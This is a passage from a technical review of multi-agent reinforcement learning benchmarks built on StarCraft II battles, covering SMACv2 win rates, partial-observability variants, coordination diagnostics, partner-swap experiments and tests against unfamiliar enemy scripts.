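Units also have their real sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range of 2. An agent therefore doesn't know before the battle which unit it will control, where it will start or how far it can shoot, so an order such as "attack enemy 3 from step 14" no longer means the same thing in every battle.

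Ellis and colleagues repeated their tests on the new maps. The blind team, trained with MAPPO, did not learn a good policy on any of them. In the value test on the three five-unit maps, hiding everything raised the error by 12 to 18 percentage points, compared with at most about 7 on the original maps. Winning on SMACv2 is therefore much better evidence that agents use what they see. However, the test battles use the same random process and enemy script as the training battles, so they provide little evidence about how agents would handle unfamiliar opponents.

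The researchers also removed the changes one at a time. With fixed starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles. Limiting an army to one unit type also made most maps easier, while restoring SMAC's fixed ranges made only a small difference. Agents without memory did clearly worse but still learned reasonable policies. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the variety of the battles, and less from what the agents cannot see.

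### Win rates on SMACv2 since 2022

In the first SMACv2 results, from 2022, each algorithm trained for 10 million steps. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, with large leads on two of the bigger Protoss maps. Win rates were very low when the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 allies against 23 enemies. The Zerg maps were the hardest for every algorithm.

Newer methods have raised these figures considerably. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced MACA, which builds on MAPPO. MACA's critic estimates an agent's contribution by comparing the result with the average result expected if that agent alone, the agent and its most closely linked teammates, or the whole team had acted differently. The table gives average win rates over five training runs of 10 million steps.

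| Map | MACA | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 54.2 |
| terran_5_vs_5 | 74.4 | 50.5 | 57.7 |
| zerg_5_vs_5 | 63.4 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| protoss_10_vs_10 | 75.8 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| terran_10_vs_10 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| zerg_10_vs_10 | 62.9 | 39.8 | 21.8 |

MAPPO and IPPO were close on two of the three five-unit maps, but with ten units a side, MAPPO led by 15 points on the Protoss map and 18 on the Zerg map. A critic that uses information from the whole team may therefore help more in larger battles, although the 2022 experiments did not find such an advantage.

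MACA won 87% to 100% of its battles on five original SMAC maps but only 79.0% on protoss_5_vs_5. *MAGIC* (2026) reports a similar contrast for its own method, which won 83% to 98% on five original maps but only 66.5% on protoss_5_vs_5. The MAPPO teams that *MAGIC* used for comparison also won less often on that map than the ones MACA was compared with (47.5% against 56.5%). The two methods had similar leads over MAPPO, 19 points for *MAGIC*'s method and 22.5 for MACA, so the figures do not show which is better.

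Differences in training length also make results harder to compare. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) treats its SMACv2 win rates as interim results rather than a ranking, because its communicating teams trained for far fewer steps than the QMIX and MAPPO teams it compares them with.

Return and win rate can also lead to different conclusions about a method. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method earned a slightly higher return than QMIX on SMACv2 but had a comparable win rate. The paper prefers return because the algorithms maximise it. Win rate is the better measure of whether a team can win a fight.

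Even in late 2026, QMIX, an established algorithm, does not come close to winning every SMACv2 battle. *MASTARS* (2026) used QMIX teams to record battles for later training and reports that they fell short of near-expert play. It is less clear how much room for improvement remains, because the result tables for MACA and MAGIC include only learning algorithms, and some random starts may be very hard for any player to win. Running a strong central script on the same battles would give a better idea of the limit.

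### Hiding enemies from part of the team

Random battles make agents look at their surroundings, but they don't necessarily make agents depend on what their teammates can see. Ellis and colleagues reserve the term "meaningful partial observability" for cases where an agent needs information that only a teammate has. This excludes information that affects nobody's choice, that the agent can infer from its own view, or that nobody on the team can discover.

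The original SMAC has little partial observability of this kind, and the extended partial observability challenge (EPO) adds it to SMACv2. The first ally to spot an enemy sees it normally from then on. The program makes one random draw for every other ally, with probability $p$ of success, and if the draw fails, that ally cannot see the enemy even at close range. If the first spotter dies, the next ally to come within sight of the enemy takes its place, and the program draws again for the rest. The recommended setting is $p = 0$, so only one ally at a time can see each enemy.

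The allies cannot send messages, so they can only share information implicitly. If one Marine walks towards an enemy that its teammates cannot see, they may infer from its movement that something is there. Focus fire under these conditions would be much stronger evidence of coordination than focus fire on a target that the whole team can see.

EPO also removes the filter on illegal actions, so agents can attempt illegal attacks, which do nothing. When the researchers kept the filter, hiding the enemies made little difference. They suspect that agents learned to favour attacking because the filter would block any impossible attack. They also gave the allies six units against five, because in equal battles the agents struggled with more basic problems and the choice of target didn't matter.

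With $p = 1$, where every agent can see everything in range, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. With $p = 0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and $p = 0.5$ was not much better. QMIX's win rate fell less than MAPPO's when the enemies were hidden, but neither algorithm learned to make up for the missing information.

Hidden information also lowers returns in ordinary SMACv2. In *HiComm*, Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared MAPPO teams whose agents had only their own views with teams whose agents also received every teammate's view. The extra views raised the average return from 14.8 to 17.4 on the Protoss map with five units a side, from 13.6 to 16.4 on the Terran map and from 12.3 to 14.9 on the Zerg map. Teammates therefore see useful things that an agent misses, although Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) question in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning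 in Cooperative MARL* how much SMACv2's redesign changed this compared with the original maps.

### Noisy observations

In SMACv2, everything an agent observes is accurate. In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023), Phan, Ritz and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because real sensors make mistakes. Their benchmark, MessySMAC, adds random errors to the observations and makes the starting states vary more.

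The test needs both varied starts and noisy observations. Noise alone would not stop a memorised plan from working, because an agent following one ignores its observations. Varied starts force the agents to use their observations, and noise makes any single observation unreliable, so they also have to remember earlier ones.

Noise also exposes a weakness in training with the global state. Phan and colleagues show this with Dec-Tiger, a small problem in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each agent can listen, which loses 1 point, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The team earns 20 points if both agents open the safe door and loses 50 if both open the tiger's door.

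Suppose the tiger is on the right, and after one round of listening one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. The reports cancel out, so each door is equally likely to be safe. Opening the same door together is therefore worth

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-50) = -15$$

points, while listening again costs the pair only 2. A value function that uses the true state assigns 20 points to opening the left door, because it includes the tiger's position. Training with it encourages the agents to open a door when the evidence they have doesn't justify the risk.

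The battle equivalent would be a Marine that learns to advance because the critic is given the enemies' exact health and positions, even though the Marine's own observations are too poor to tell whether advancing is safe. Phan and colleagues replace the true state in training with the memories of all the agents' networks, which reflect what the agents have observed. Their method was competitive with state-based training on the original SMAC maps and better on Dec-Tiger and MessySMAC. The original maps could not have revealed this weakness in state-based training, because their observations contain no noise and their starting conditions barely vary.

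## Checking whether the agents respond to each other

Five Marines can focus their fire without responding to each other if each one attacks the weakest enemy in view. If four of them stopped shooting, the fifth would still attack the weakest enemy. Neither a count of focus fire nor an open-loop test can distinguish this team from one whose members respond to each other.

Rashid and colleagues write that micromanagement requires agents to execute "strictly coordinated actions", but a team can win without them. To find out whether the agents in a particular team respond to each other, a researcher can look for statistical dependence between their choices in the battle logs, or change one agent and see whether the others act differently. Analysing logs takes less effort, but the results are harder to interpret because agents that watch the same battle tend to make related choices even when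 they don't respond to each other.

### Mutual information in three small cases

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the choices $X$ and $Y$ of two agents, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the agents choose $x$ and $y$ together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities of each choice on its own. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. If the choices are independent, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y)$, so every logarithm and the total are 0. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, measures the dependence that remains once a third quantity $Z$ is known. It repeats the calculation for each value of $Z$ and averages the results.

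Take two Marines, A and B, facing two enemies. Before each step, a coin toss decides which enemy is weaker.

If both Marines attack the weaker enemy, they both shoot enemy 1 half the time and both shoot enemy 2 the other half. Each of these outcomes has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the Marines chose independently, so

$$I = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1 \text{ bit.}$$

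Once an analyst knows which enemy is weaker, both targets are certain, so A's target doesn't help predict B's and the conditional mutual information is 0. The entire bit of mutual information between the targets came from the agents' shared view of the enemies.

If both Marines always attack enemy 1, that outcome has probability 1, and the mutual information is $\log_2 1 = 0$. The Marines agree perfectly, but B's target is always the same, so knowing A's target doesn't make it easier to predict.

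Now suppose A chooses its target at random at each step, while B watches and attacks A's target one step later. A has made a new choice by then, so the two targets within a single step are independent and their mutual information is 0. The mutual information between A's target at one step and B's at the next is 1 bit. B's earlier choices don't account for that bit, since they match only A's older choices. This is the only case in which one Marine responds to the other, and a measure that compares choices within the same step misses it.

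### Six diagnostics of a trained team

Tessera and colleagues built diagnostics based on these ideas and applied them to 37 scenarios in an audit published at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. Twelve come from SMAX, a fast remake of the StarCraft battles written with the numerical computing library JAX. Nine of those copy original SMAC maps, and the other three use randomly drawn armies in the style of SMACv2.

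The researchers trained IPPO and MAPPO teams with and without memory, ten times per scenario, and gave each agent its own network. They then calculated six quantities for the trained teams.

| Diagnostic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | $J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{no memory}})$ | How much return memory adds |
| History–action relevance | $I(h_t^i;\, u_t^i \mid o_t^i)$ | How much an agent's past says about its action, beyond its current observation |
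| Observation–action relevance | $I(o_t^i;\, u_t^i)$ | How much the current observation says about the action |
| Private information flow | $I(\tau_{t-1}^i, o_t^i;\, u_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j, o_t^j)$ | How much agent $i$'s information says about agent $j$'s action, beyond $j$'s own information |
| Action–action coupling | $I(u_t^i;\, u_t^j \mid o_t^i, o_t^j)$ | How far two agents' actions in the same step depend on each other, beyond what both currently see |
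| Directed action information | $\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{t-1}^i;\, u_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ | How much agent $i$'s past says about agent $j$'s next action, beyond $j$'s own past |

$J$ is the average return, $o$ an observation, $u$ an action, $\tau$ a history of observations and actions, and $T$ the length of the battle. $h$ is the agent's memory, or a window of recent observations if its network has no memory. Tessera and colleagues divide each of the five information measures by the uncertainty about the action it predicts, so the scores run from 0 to 1.

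Before this division, action–action coupling is 0 in all three Marine cases. In the first case, the divided score is undefined because the current observations determine both targets, so the uncertainty in the divisor is 0. Directed action information is 0 in the first case, where the coin toss is new at every step, and 1 from A to B in the third. For Marines that always attack enemy 1, both divided scores are undefined. Some of the audit's simulated-robot tasks also had undefined scores.

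Estimates of mutual information from a limited number of battles are often above 0 even when the quantities are independent. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffle the order of each agent's actions within each battle and recalculate every score. A Marine that attacked enemy 1 in 40% of its steps still does so after the shuffle, but at different moments, so its actions no longer line up with those of other agents. They treat an information score as meaningful if it exceeds the average score on the shuffled data.

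For each scenario, the audit takes the highest score of any agent in any of the four training set-ups, so one agent in one kind of team is enough for a "yes". The memory question has a stricter rule, which requires teams with memory to earn a significantly higher return than matched teams without it and to have history–action relevance above the shuffled score.

### Results on the SMAX battles

| Question | Original-style maps | SMACv2-style maps |
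|---|---|---|
| Does memory help? | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Does a teammate's information help predict an action? | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Do actions in the same step depend on each other? | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Does a teammate's past help predict an action? | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

Memory helped on every SMAX map, but on only 16 of the 37 scenarios overall. On SMAX's own reward scale, the median gain ranged from 0.17 on 6h_vs_8z to 1.24 on 2s3z. These gains may not come from remembering teammates, since an agent could also use memory to track an enemy that has moved out of sight.

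Tessera and colleagues conclude from the bottom two rows that agents on the SMACv2-style maps coordinate through a sequence of positions rather than simultaneous actions. That fits the suggestion that Marines can correct each other's choices half a second later instead of agreeing in advance. In the audit, a teammate's information was also useful on two thirds of the old-style maps and two thirds of the new-style maps. SMACv2's designers wanted hidden information to matter more than on the original maps, but this measure shows no increase.

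On 5m_vs_6m, an agent's observation predicts its action far better than its teammates' behavior does. For MAPPO teams with memory, the agent's current observation accounts for 58% of the uncertainty about its action. A teammate's past accounts for 10% of the uncertainty that remains once the agent's own past is known, and a teammate's action in the same step accounts for 2% of what remains once the current observations are known. For IPPO teams without memory, the last two figures are both 1%.

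### What the diagnostics can establish

A map can easily get a "yes" by chance, because a score that contained only noise could beat the average of the shuffled scores about half the time, and each map has four tries, one per training set-up. A "no" is therefore more informative than a "yes". The audit also trained every agent separately, while most SMAC teams share one network, so its counts may not apply to those teams.

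A more basic problem is that a high score doesn't prove that one agent is responding to another. According to the audit's decision rule, directed action information above the shuffled level indicates "genuine causal influence from past actions". But later in the same paper, Tessera and colleagues correctly concede that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causal relationships. Suppose Marine A walks ahead of Marine B. An enemy comes round a corner, A sees it and fires, and a step later B sees it and fires too. A's past predicts B's action better than B's own past does, so the score rises, although B would have fired even if A had not been there.

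Directed action information can reflect real influence, but a shared environment can raise it too. In a small game called Speaker–Listener, one agent knows the goal and the other must reach it guided only by the first agent's messages. The score there was above 0.15, the highest of the three small games that the researchers studied in detail, as expected when one agent depends on another.

Private information flow has the opposite defect, because its true value is 0 for every decentralised team, even one whose members watch each other closely. Each network in such a team selects its action from its own inputs alone, so once those inputs are known exactly, nothing a teammate has seen or done can improve the prediction of that action. The positive results on eight SMAX maps must therefore come from imperfect estimation. An agent's inputs are long lists of numbers, and if the estimator accounts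 for them only roughly, a teammate's observation of the same battle can supply some of the missing information.

Shuffling does not correct for this, because it breaks the link between each agent's actions and its own observations as well as the link between teammates. The shuffled data therefore contain no such leftover dependence to compare with. Action–action coupling has the same problem for agents without memory. For agents with memory, its true value can be above 0 because the formula holds only the current observations fixed. However, two agents that remember the same earlier event will produce coupling even if they don't respond to each other.

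Of the 37 scenarios in the audit, 30 showed dependence over time and 24 showed it within a step. Ten showed only dependence over time, so just four showed only same-step coupling. These counts are evidence against another claim in the paper's abstract, that coordination often relies on brittle coupling within a step instead of influence over time.

Atif and Atif (2026) ran into the same difficulty with simpler agents. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, they trained pairs of predators to chase prey on a small grid and measured how much one predator's move revealed about the other's in the same situation. They had planned to use this measure to separate direct coordination from coordination through the environment, but found that it rises whenever both predators react to the same thing.

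It also rose for a more trivial reason, which was how the predators broke ties. When several moves looked equally good, some predators always took the first on the list, a move to the right. In all 12 combinations of learning method and setting, their moves depended on each other more than those of predators that broke ties at random, but they never met the study's standard for coordination. Exact ties are rare in neural networks, but a SMAC team that shares one network could have a similar habit, such as preferring enemies with low numbers.

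### Swapping in a partner from another training run

Experiments can separate these explanations better than logs can. The most common experiment mixes agents from two teams that trained separately. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) did this with agents for the card game Hanabi and reported a grid in which each cell gives the average score of one agent playing 1,000 games with another. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, uses the term cross-play for an agent's score with new partners and adaptation regret for how that score compares with its score with its old partners.

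A swap detects a convention, which is one of several workable agreements. *NestRL* (2026) defines a convention as any joint solution of the game that the players might settle on, and calls two conventions incompatible if mixing them no longer gives a solution. For example, if one pair of Marines always attacks enemy 1 and another pair always attacks enemy 2, each pair focuses its fire, but a team with one Marine from each pair splits its fire.

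*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) ran such swaps in SMAC, after training five teams with each of five algorithms for 20 million steps. For a battle with five Marines, the researchers combined one, two, three or four agents from one team with the rest from another, ran 128 battles for each split and averaged the returns. The table compares each algorithm's return when its agents fight beside their own teammates with its return when they fight beside agents trained with the other algorithms. The intended maximum return is 20.

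| Algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, own team | 5m_vs_6m, mixed | 10m_vs_11m, own team | 10m_vs_11m, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 17.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| QMIX | 17.9 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| IPPO | 16.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| MAPPO | 18.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

On 5m_vs_6m, mixed teams earned roughly the return of a team that kills five of the six enemies and then loses. All four algorithms did well with their own teammates, so weak partners cannot explain the drop in return. On 10m_vs_11m, mixed teams kept about 90% of the return, perhaps because one Marine's choice matters less in a larger army.

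The researchers also mixed agents from different training runs of the same algorithm. Overall, teams that had trained together did better. Because the researchers wanted partners with distinct habits, they then dropped the tasks where this difference was not significant, including 3m, 8m and 6h_vs_8z. Published results therefore probably overstate how much swapping partners hurts performance on a typical SMAC map. The designers of 6h_vs_8z expected a winning team to focus its fire, and whatever tactic the teams learned there seems to work with partners from another run.

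Swapping in unfamiliar partners shows whether agents relied on their old partners' habits, but not directly whether they respond to each other. Marines that each attack the weakest enemy perform just as well after a swap if their new partners follow the same rule. Marines that have memorised which targets belong to whom can perform much worse, even though they never looked at their partners. Agents that do respond to each other may cope well with a new partner, or they may get stuck. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a task in which adaptive agents deadlock, each repeating non-committal actions while it waits for the other to choose.

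Its remedy is to train agents to search for a better convention before they settle on one. These agents scored 10–50% higher than other methods when their partners adapted, but up to 5% lower when their partners never changed.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* uses a deliberately simple game to show that agents can rely on their partners without responding to them. At every step, each of four agents picks an action and predicts the actions of the others, and the team's reward is the share of correct predictions. Agents that trained together scored between 9.6 and 10.0. Blind agents, which received no observations, still scored 8.9 to 9.2 because they had learned to act predictably.

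The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a fixed rule. Scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, and the sighted agents did no better than the blind ones. In another experiment, two agents trained from the start with two partners that repeated a fixed cycle of actions, beginning at a random point. No prearranged habit could work, and agents with memory learned to recognise and predict the cycle. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Standard algorithms can therefore learn to respond to partners, but they tend not to when a shared habit earns the same reward.

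*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* has a similar result in StarCraft. Its POAM-AHT method trains a single agent beside teammates it does not control, with an extra network that predicts what they see and do. On the kiting map 3s_vs_5z, mixed teams with these agents earned 19.1 on average, while those of the five ordinary algorithms earned between 10.8 and 13.8. On 5m_vs_6m, the mixed POAM-AHT teams earned 11.1, no better than QMIX. The agents may have done well on 3s_vs_5z by adapting to their partners. They may also kite well enough that the partner hardly matters, since teams made up entirely of POAM-AHT agents earned 20.2.

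The number of training runs limits what any swap experiment can show. Five runs on each side give 25 pairings, but these are not independent results because they share the same models. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) tested all 25 with 200 games each, and notes that an ordinary confidence interval over the pairings may be too narrow for this reason. Resampling the training runs is safer.

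### Removing or altering one agent

Another experiment removes a teammate. If the agents respond to each other, the survivors should adjust, for instance by firing another shot at an enemy that the missing Marine would have finished. But a smaller team also has less firepower, so it will do worse whether or not its members were responding to each other.

*Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) suggests a control for this, although it uses the idea to vary the units' abilities, not to test how they respond to each other. Some of its StarCraft tasks lower the units' accuracy or health by a total of one unit's worth. For example, three units with accuracies of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 have lost 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1 unit's worth of accuracy. A researcher could compare a team that has lost a Marine with a full team whose accuracy has fallen by the same amount. If the team missing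 a Marine does much worse, that Marine contributed something besides its shots. It may have coordinated with the others, or it may just have drawn enemy fire.

Replacing the teammate with one that acts at random keeps the number of agents the same. Atif and Atif use this to test whether a pair achieves more than its members do separately. Let $C(A,B)$ be the number of captures per step when predators A and B hunt together, and let $R$ be a predator that moves at random. The gain from teamwork is

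$$G = C(A,B) - C(A,R) - C(R,B) + C(R,R)$$

Suppose two random predators make 2 captures in 100 steps, trained predator A with a random partner makes 5, and trained predator B with a random partner makes 6. A adds 3 captures and B adds 4, so A and B should make 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 together if they hunt independently. If the trained pair makes 12, then $G$ is 12 − 9 = 3.

On a five-by-five grid, the trained predators ended up close together at a capture more often than random predators in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method and setting. However, $G$ was reliably positive in only two of the 24, and those two gains disappeared when the predators always took their best moves. On an eight-by-eight grid, $G$ was not reliably positive in any combination. Atif and Atif note that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern. Such predators are comparable to Marines that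 each attack the weakest enemy.

The measure $G$ can detect teamwork. On the small grid with faster prey, $G$ rose clearly when a central rule chose both predators' moves together, and the average time to capture two prey fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7. The experiment's main limitation is that one predator can catch prey alone, so the task never required cooperation.

Applying this formula to StarCraft needs a different comparison, because $G$ would be positive even for two Marines that ignore each other but attack the same target. Killing an enemy early prevents its later shots, so the pair will survive longer and deal more damage than the sum of what each adds beside a random partner. A fairer benchmark is the value of $G$ for two Marines that run the "attack the weakest" script.

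The most direct test changes what one agent sees of another and nothing else:

1. Record many moments from ordinary battles in which Marine B has at least two enemies in range, together with the state of its memory.
2. Calculate the probabilities that B's network gives to each action.
3. Replace the entries in B's observation that describe Marine A with entries from another battle, and leave the entries for the enemies and B itself unchanged.
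4. Calculate the probabilities again and measure how much they moved.

To test whether agent B responds to agent A, a researcher can replace the entries about A in B's observation and see how much B's action probabilities change. This requires no new battle, and the replacement must have caused any change because everything else stays the same. If the probabilities hardly change, B is not using its current view of A. B's memory may still hold earlier information about A, so a stricter test replaces the entries over several steps in a row. SMAC's standard observations don't include which enemy a teammate is attacking, so B can react to A's target only by inferring it. A large change in B's choices doesn't prove that the response helps. To check that, the researcher can play full battles with the replaced entries and see whether the win rate falls.

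### Searching for battles in which coordination fails

Average results can hide rare situations in which a team that usually works together fails to do so. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) present a way to find these situations without running every possible battle. They define a coordination failure as one caused by agents making incompatible choices, rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone.

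Their method, DisQ, relies on the fact that agents with a shared reward should expect about the same future return. It takes each agent's highest Q-value in the starting state, the return it expects from its best action, and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left|\, \max_{u} Q_i(o^i, u) - \max_{u} Q_j(o^j, u) \,\right|$$

If one agent's expected return is 100 and its partner's is 20, the gap is 80. The program first measures the gap in 25 episodes and sets a threshold that about 10% of starting states exceed. It then generates more starting states and runs an episode only from those above the threshold. An episode counts as a failure if its reward is in the lowest 5% of the same team's rewards from random starts.

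DisQ's best result came in the game Speaker–Listener, with agents that each trained their own network. Combined with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new starting states from the ones with the worst results, DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes (23%), while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 (5%). But in a game about covering landmarks, where three agents shared a network, DisQ with random starting states found failures less often than random testing did (3.4% against 5.0%).

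In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, the method made no useful difference. In 63% to 85% of failures, there was never a large gap between the agents' expected returns, so the gap could not be used to predict those failures. Agents can also expect the same return and still choose actions that clash. For example, two Marines may both expect to win but waste a shot by firing at the same dying enemy.

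The failures that DisQ finds are low scores, which may only mean that one agent played badly. Gross and colleagues checked how often these failures involved a visible clash between agents. In the landmark game with two separately trained agents, the agents collided in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Collisions were therefore more common in failures, but in both setups more than half of the failures involved none.

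None of the four test games is StarCraft, and the method applies to only some StarCraft teams. It needs each agent to estimate the team's whole return, as independent Q-learners do. MAPPO normally trains one critic for all agents, so there are no separate estimates to compare. In VDN, each agent's value is one part of a sum, and two agents' parts can differ widely without the agents disagreeing about the team's return. The method also needs varied starting states, which SMACv2 provides but the original SMAC maps hardly offer.

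A similar check works without Q-values. A researcher can run a team from many random SMACv2 starts and pick out the battles that the team loses but a good script wins. The researcher then replays each of these battles several times, with the script controlling a different agent each time. If replacing only one particular agent leads to a win, that agent was probably playing badly. If replacing either of two agents leads to a win, their choices probably clashed.

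## Testing against unfamiliar opponents

A team whose agents respond to the battle and to each other can still depend on the habits of one enemy. Agents that train against the same script for millions of steps earn reward for any trick that beats it, even one that no other opponent would fall for. A team that relies on such tricks has overfitted to its opponent, and its high win rate drops sharply when the script changes. To test for this, a researcher can freeze the trained team, edit the enemy's script and measure the win rate again.

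Deng and colleagues report that enemies in the original SMAC get stuck at the allied starting point if they reach it without meeting anyone. On the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, many trained teams exploit this by hiding first and then attacking the enemies one at a time. A replay would show several units killing an isolated Zealot together, but the plan works only against an army that stops looking for its opponents. SMACv2 randomizes armies and starting positions, but the problem remains because its enemies also follow a single fixed command.

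### Two scripts that call for opposite responses

A small change to the enemy can reverse what a good team should do. Deng and colleagues wrote two simple enemy scripts for 10m_vs_11m, one in which every enemy shoots the closest Marine and one in which every enemy shoots the Marine with the least health. A third version picks one of the two scripts at random. They trained QMIX and MAPPO for 2 million steps against each version.

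Against either script alone, both algorithms won all or nearly all of their battles. When the enemy's script was chosen at random, QMIX won 36.9% and MAPPO 39.4%. The replays suggest that this is because the scripts call for opposite responses from a wounded Marine. When enemies shoot the closest Marine, the wounded one should step back so that they turn to a healthier teammate. When they shoot the weakest, it should step forward and draw their fire while the others attack. SMAC observations don't show whom the enemies are shooting at, so the agents have to infer the script from whose health is falling.

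That uncertainty can't fully explain the low win rates. A team that had mastered one script and lost every battle against the other would still have won about half the time. Both algorithms did worse, so the conflicting experience probably slowed learning. The average value estimates are consistent with this, at 1.03 against the "closest" script, 0.76 against the "weakest" script and 0.58 against a random choice of the two.

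### SMAC-HARD before and after

SMAC-HARD applies the same idea to 23 SMAC maps. Its enemies use scripts written by a language model, chosen at random with equal probabilities by default. Deng and colleagues trained some teams against this mixture. For their black-box test, they trained other teams for 10 million steps against SMAC's default enemy, then tested them against the new scripts.

Each cell below gives QMIX's win rate first and MAPPO's second, in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

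| Map | Default enemy, 2M steps | Mixed scripts, 2M steps | Mixed scripts, 10M steps | Trained on default, tested on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 98 / 99 | 99 / 62 | 99 / 100 | 1 / 10 |
| 2s3z | 97 / 94 | 34 / 70 | 41 / 87 | 5 / 12 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95 / 69 | 36 / 38 | 68 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| MMM | 98 / 93 | 82 / 25 | 99 / 33 | 0 / 0 |
| MMM2 | 79 / 45 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 19 | 0 / 0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 92 / 94 | 10 / 65 | 79 / 97 | 62 / 34 |
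| 3s_vs_5z | 78 / 97 | 21 / 75 | 34 / 94 | 53 / 54 |

With equal training, most teams did much worse against the mixture, and longer training recovered part of the loss. But the new scripts are not harder on every map. On bane_vs_bane, QMIX won 78% of games against the default enemy and 96% against the mixture.

The black-box results are far worse. Besides QMIX and MAPPO, the test covered QPLEX, a successor to QMIX that weights the agents' contributions with an attention mechanism, and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO whose agents need not share parameters. On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms won a single battle. These opponents can be beaten. On the MMM map, QMIX teams that trained against the new scripts won 99% of their battles, while QMIX teams that trained for just as long against the default enemy won none.

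Policies transferred best on the maps where three Stalkers fight a group of Zealots. QPLEX won 36% of its black-box battles against three Zealots, 51% against four and 86% against five. MAPPO won 41%, 45% and 54%. Deng and colleagues explain that an aggressive attack is enough to beat three Zealots in the original SMAC, while larger groups force the Stalkers to kite properly. Kiting should work against many scripts because it exploits the Zealots' lack of range rather than their choice of target.

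The pattern has exceptions. QMIX won more often against four Zealots (75%) than against five (53%), and HAPPO won no battles against either group. The researchers did not count hits per shot or kiting cycles, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

Besides changing the enemy's rules for the black-box test, Deng and colleagues rebuilt the maps for two players and rewrote part of SMAC's code. Their results tables don't include a control in which the frozen teams fight on the rebuilt maps against the old attack-move order. That control would show how much of the drop comes from the new scripts.

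Training against mixed opponents can also make an algorithm fail late. On 3m, QPLEX won 99.6% of its battles after 2 million steps but only 4.4% after 10 million. Deng and colleagues suggest that the more variable returns can cause an attention mechanism to collapse. *MARPO* reports an average of 5.7% for QPLEX on the same map, so the failure is probably not limited to one group's runs.

Newer algorithms learn to play better against mixed opponents. The method in *MARPO*, which also uses the next step of each recorded battle when it updates the policy, won 74.3% on 10m_vs_11m, compared with 53.0% for MAPPO. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) introduces a relative of QMIX that tracks the second- and third-best joint actions during training, so it can switch quickly when its estimate of the best one changes.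 It beat every method it was compared with on three mixed-opponent maps. On 5m_vs_6m, its agents first learned to attack at once for easy kills and later learned to get into a better formation before attacking.

Both studies trained and tested their teams on the same mixture of opponents, so their results are evidence that one team can learn to fight several known opponents, but not that it can fight an unknown one. The names can also mislead, because Jo and colleagues use "SMAC-Hard+" for difficult maps from the original SMAC, where the enemy is still the default one.

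### Learned teams as opponents

Unlike a fixed script, an enemy that learns can look for weaknesses in the allied team. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the StarCraft II battle arena (SC2BA), where learned teams fight each other. The two sides have mirrored starting positions and views of the map. The reward subtracts points for a team's own losses and for defeats and draws, so neither side gains by avoiding the fight.

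The arena has two modes. In paired mode, two algorithms train against each other at the same time for 10 million steps. In mixed mode, one algorithm trains for 2 million steps against eight frozen learned teams and the game's built-in bot. The program picks one of these nine opponents at random for each battle.

Li and colleagues tested eight algorithms, including VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and COMA. In paired mode on seven symmetric maps, win rates rose and fell throughout training because each side kept adapting to the other. DOP, an actor-critic method that splits the critic's estimate among the agents, led on four maps for most of training, and QMIX led on two. The gaps between algorithms were small with three Marines a side and grew with larger or more varied armies. In mixed mode, where the opponents stayed fixed, win rates climbed more steadily, and DOP reached an average of about 80% across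 ten maps.

One extra unit mattered more than all these differences. COMA had done worst on the symmetric maps, so the researchers gave it six Marines and had each algorithm fight it with five. Almost all the teams of five failed, including DOP's.

Li and colleagues conclude that current algorithms cope badly with unequal armies. The arithmetic of the battle suggests a simpler reason. Under Lanchester's square law, a standard model of ranged combat, an army's strength grows with the square of its size when all units fight equally well. Six Marines should therefore beat five with about

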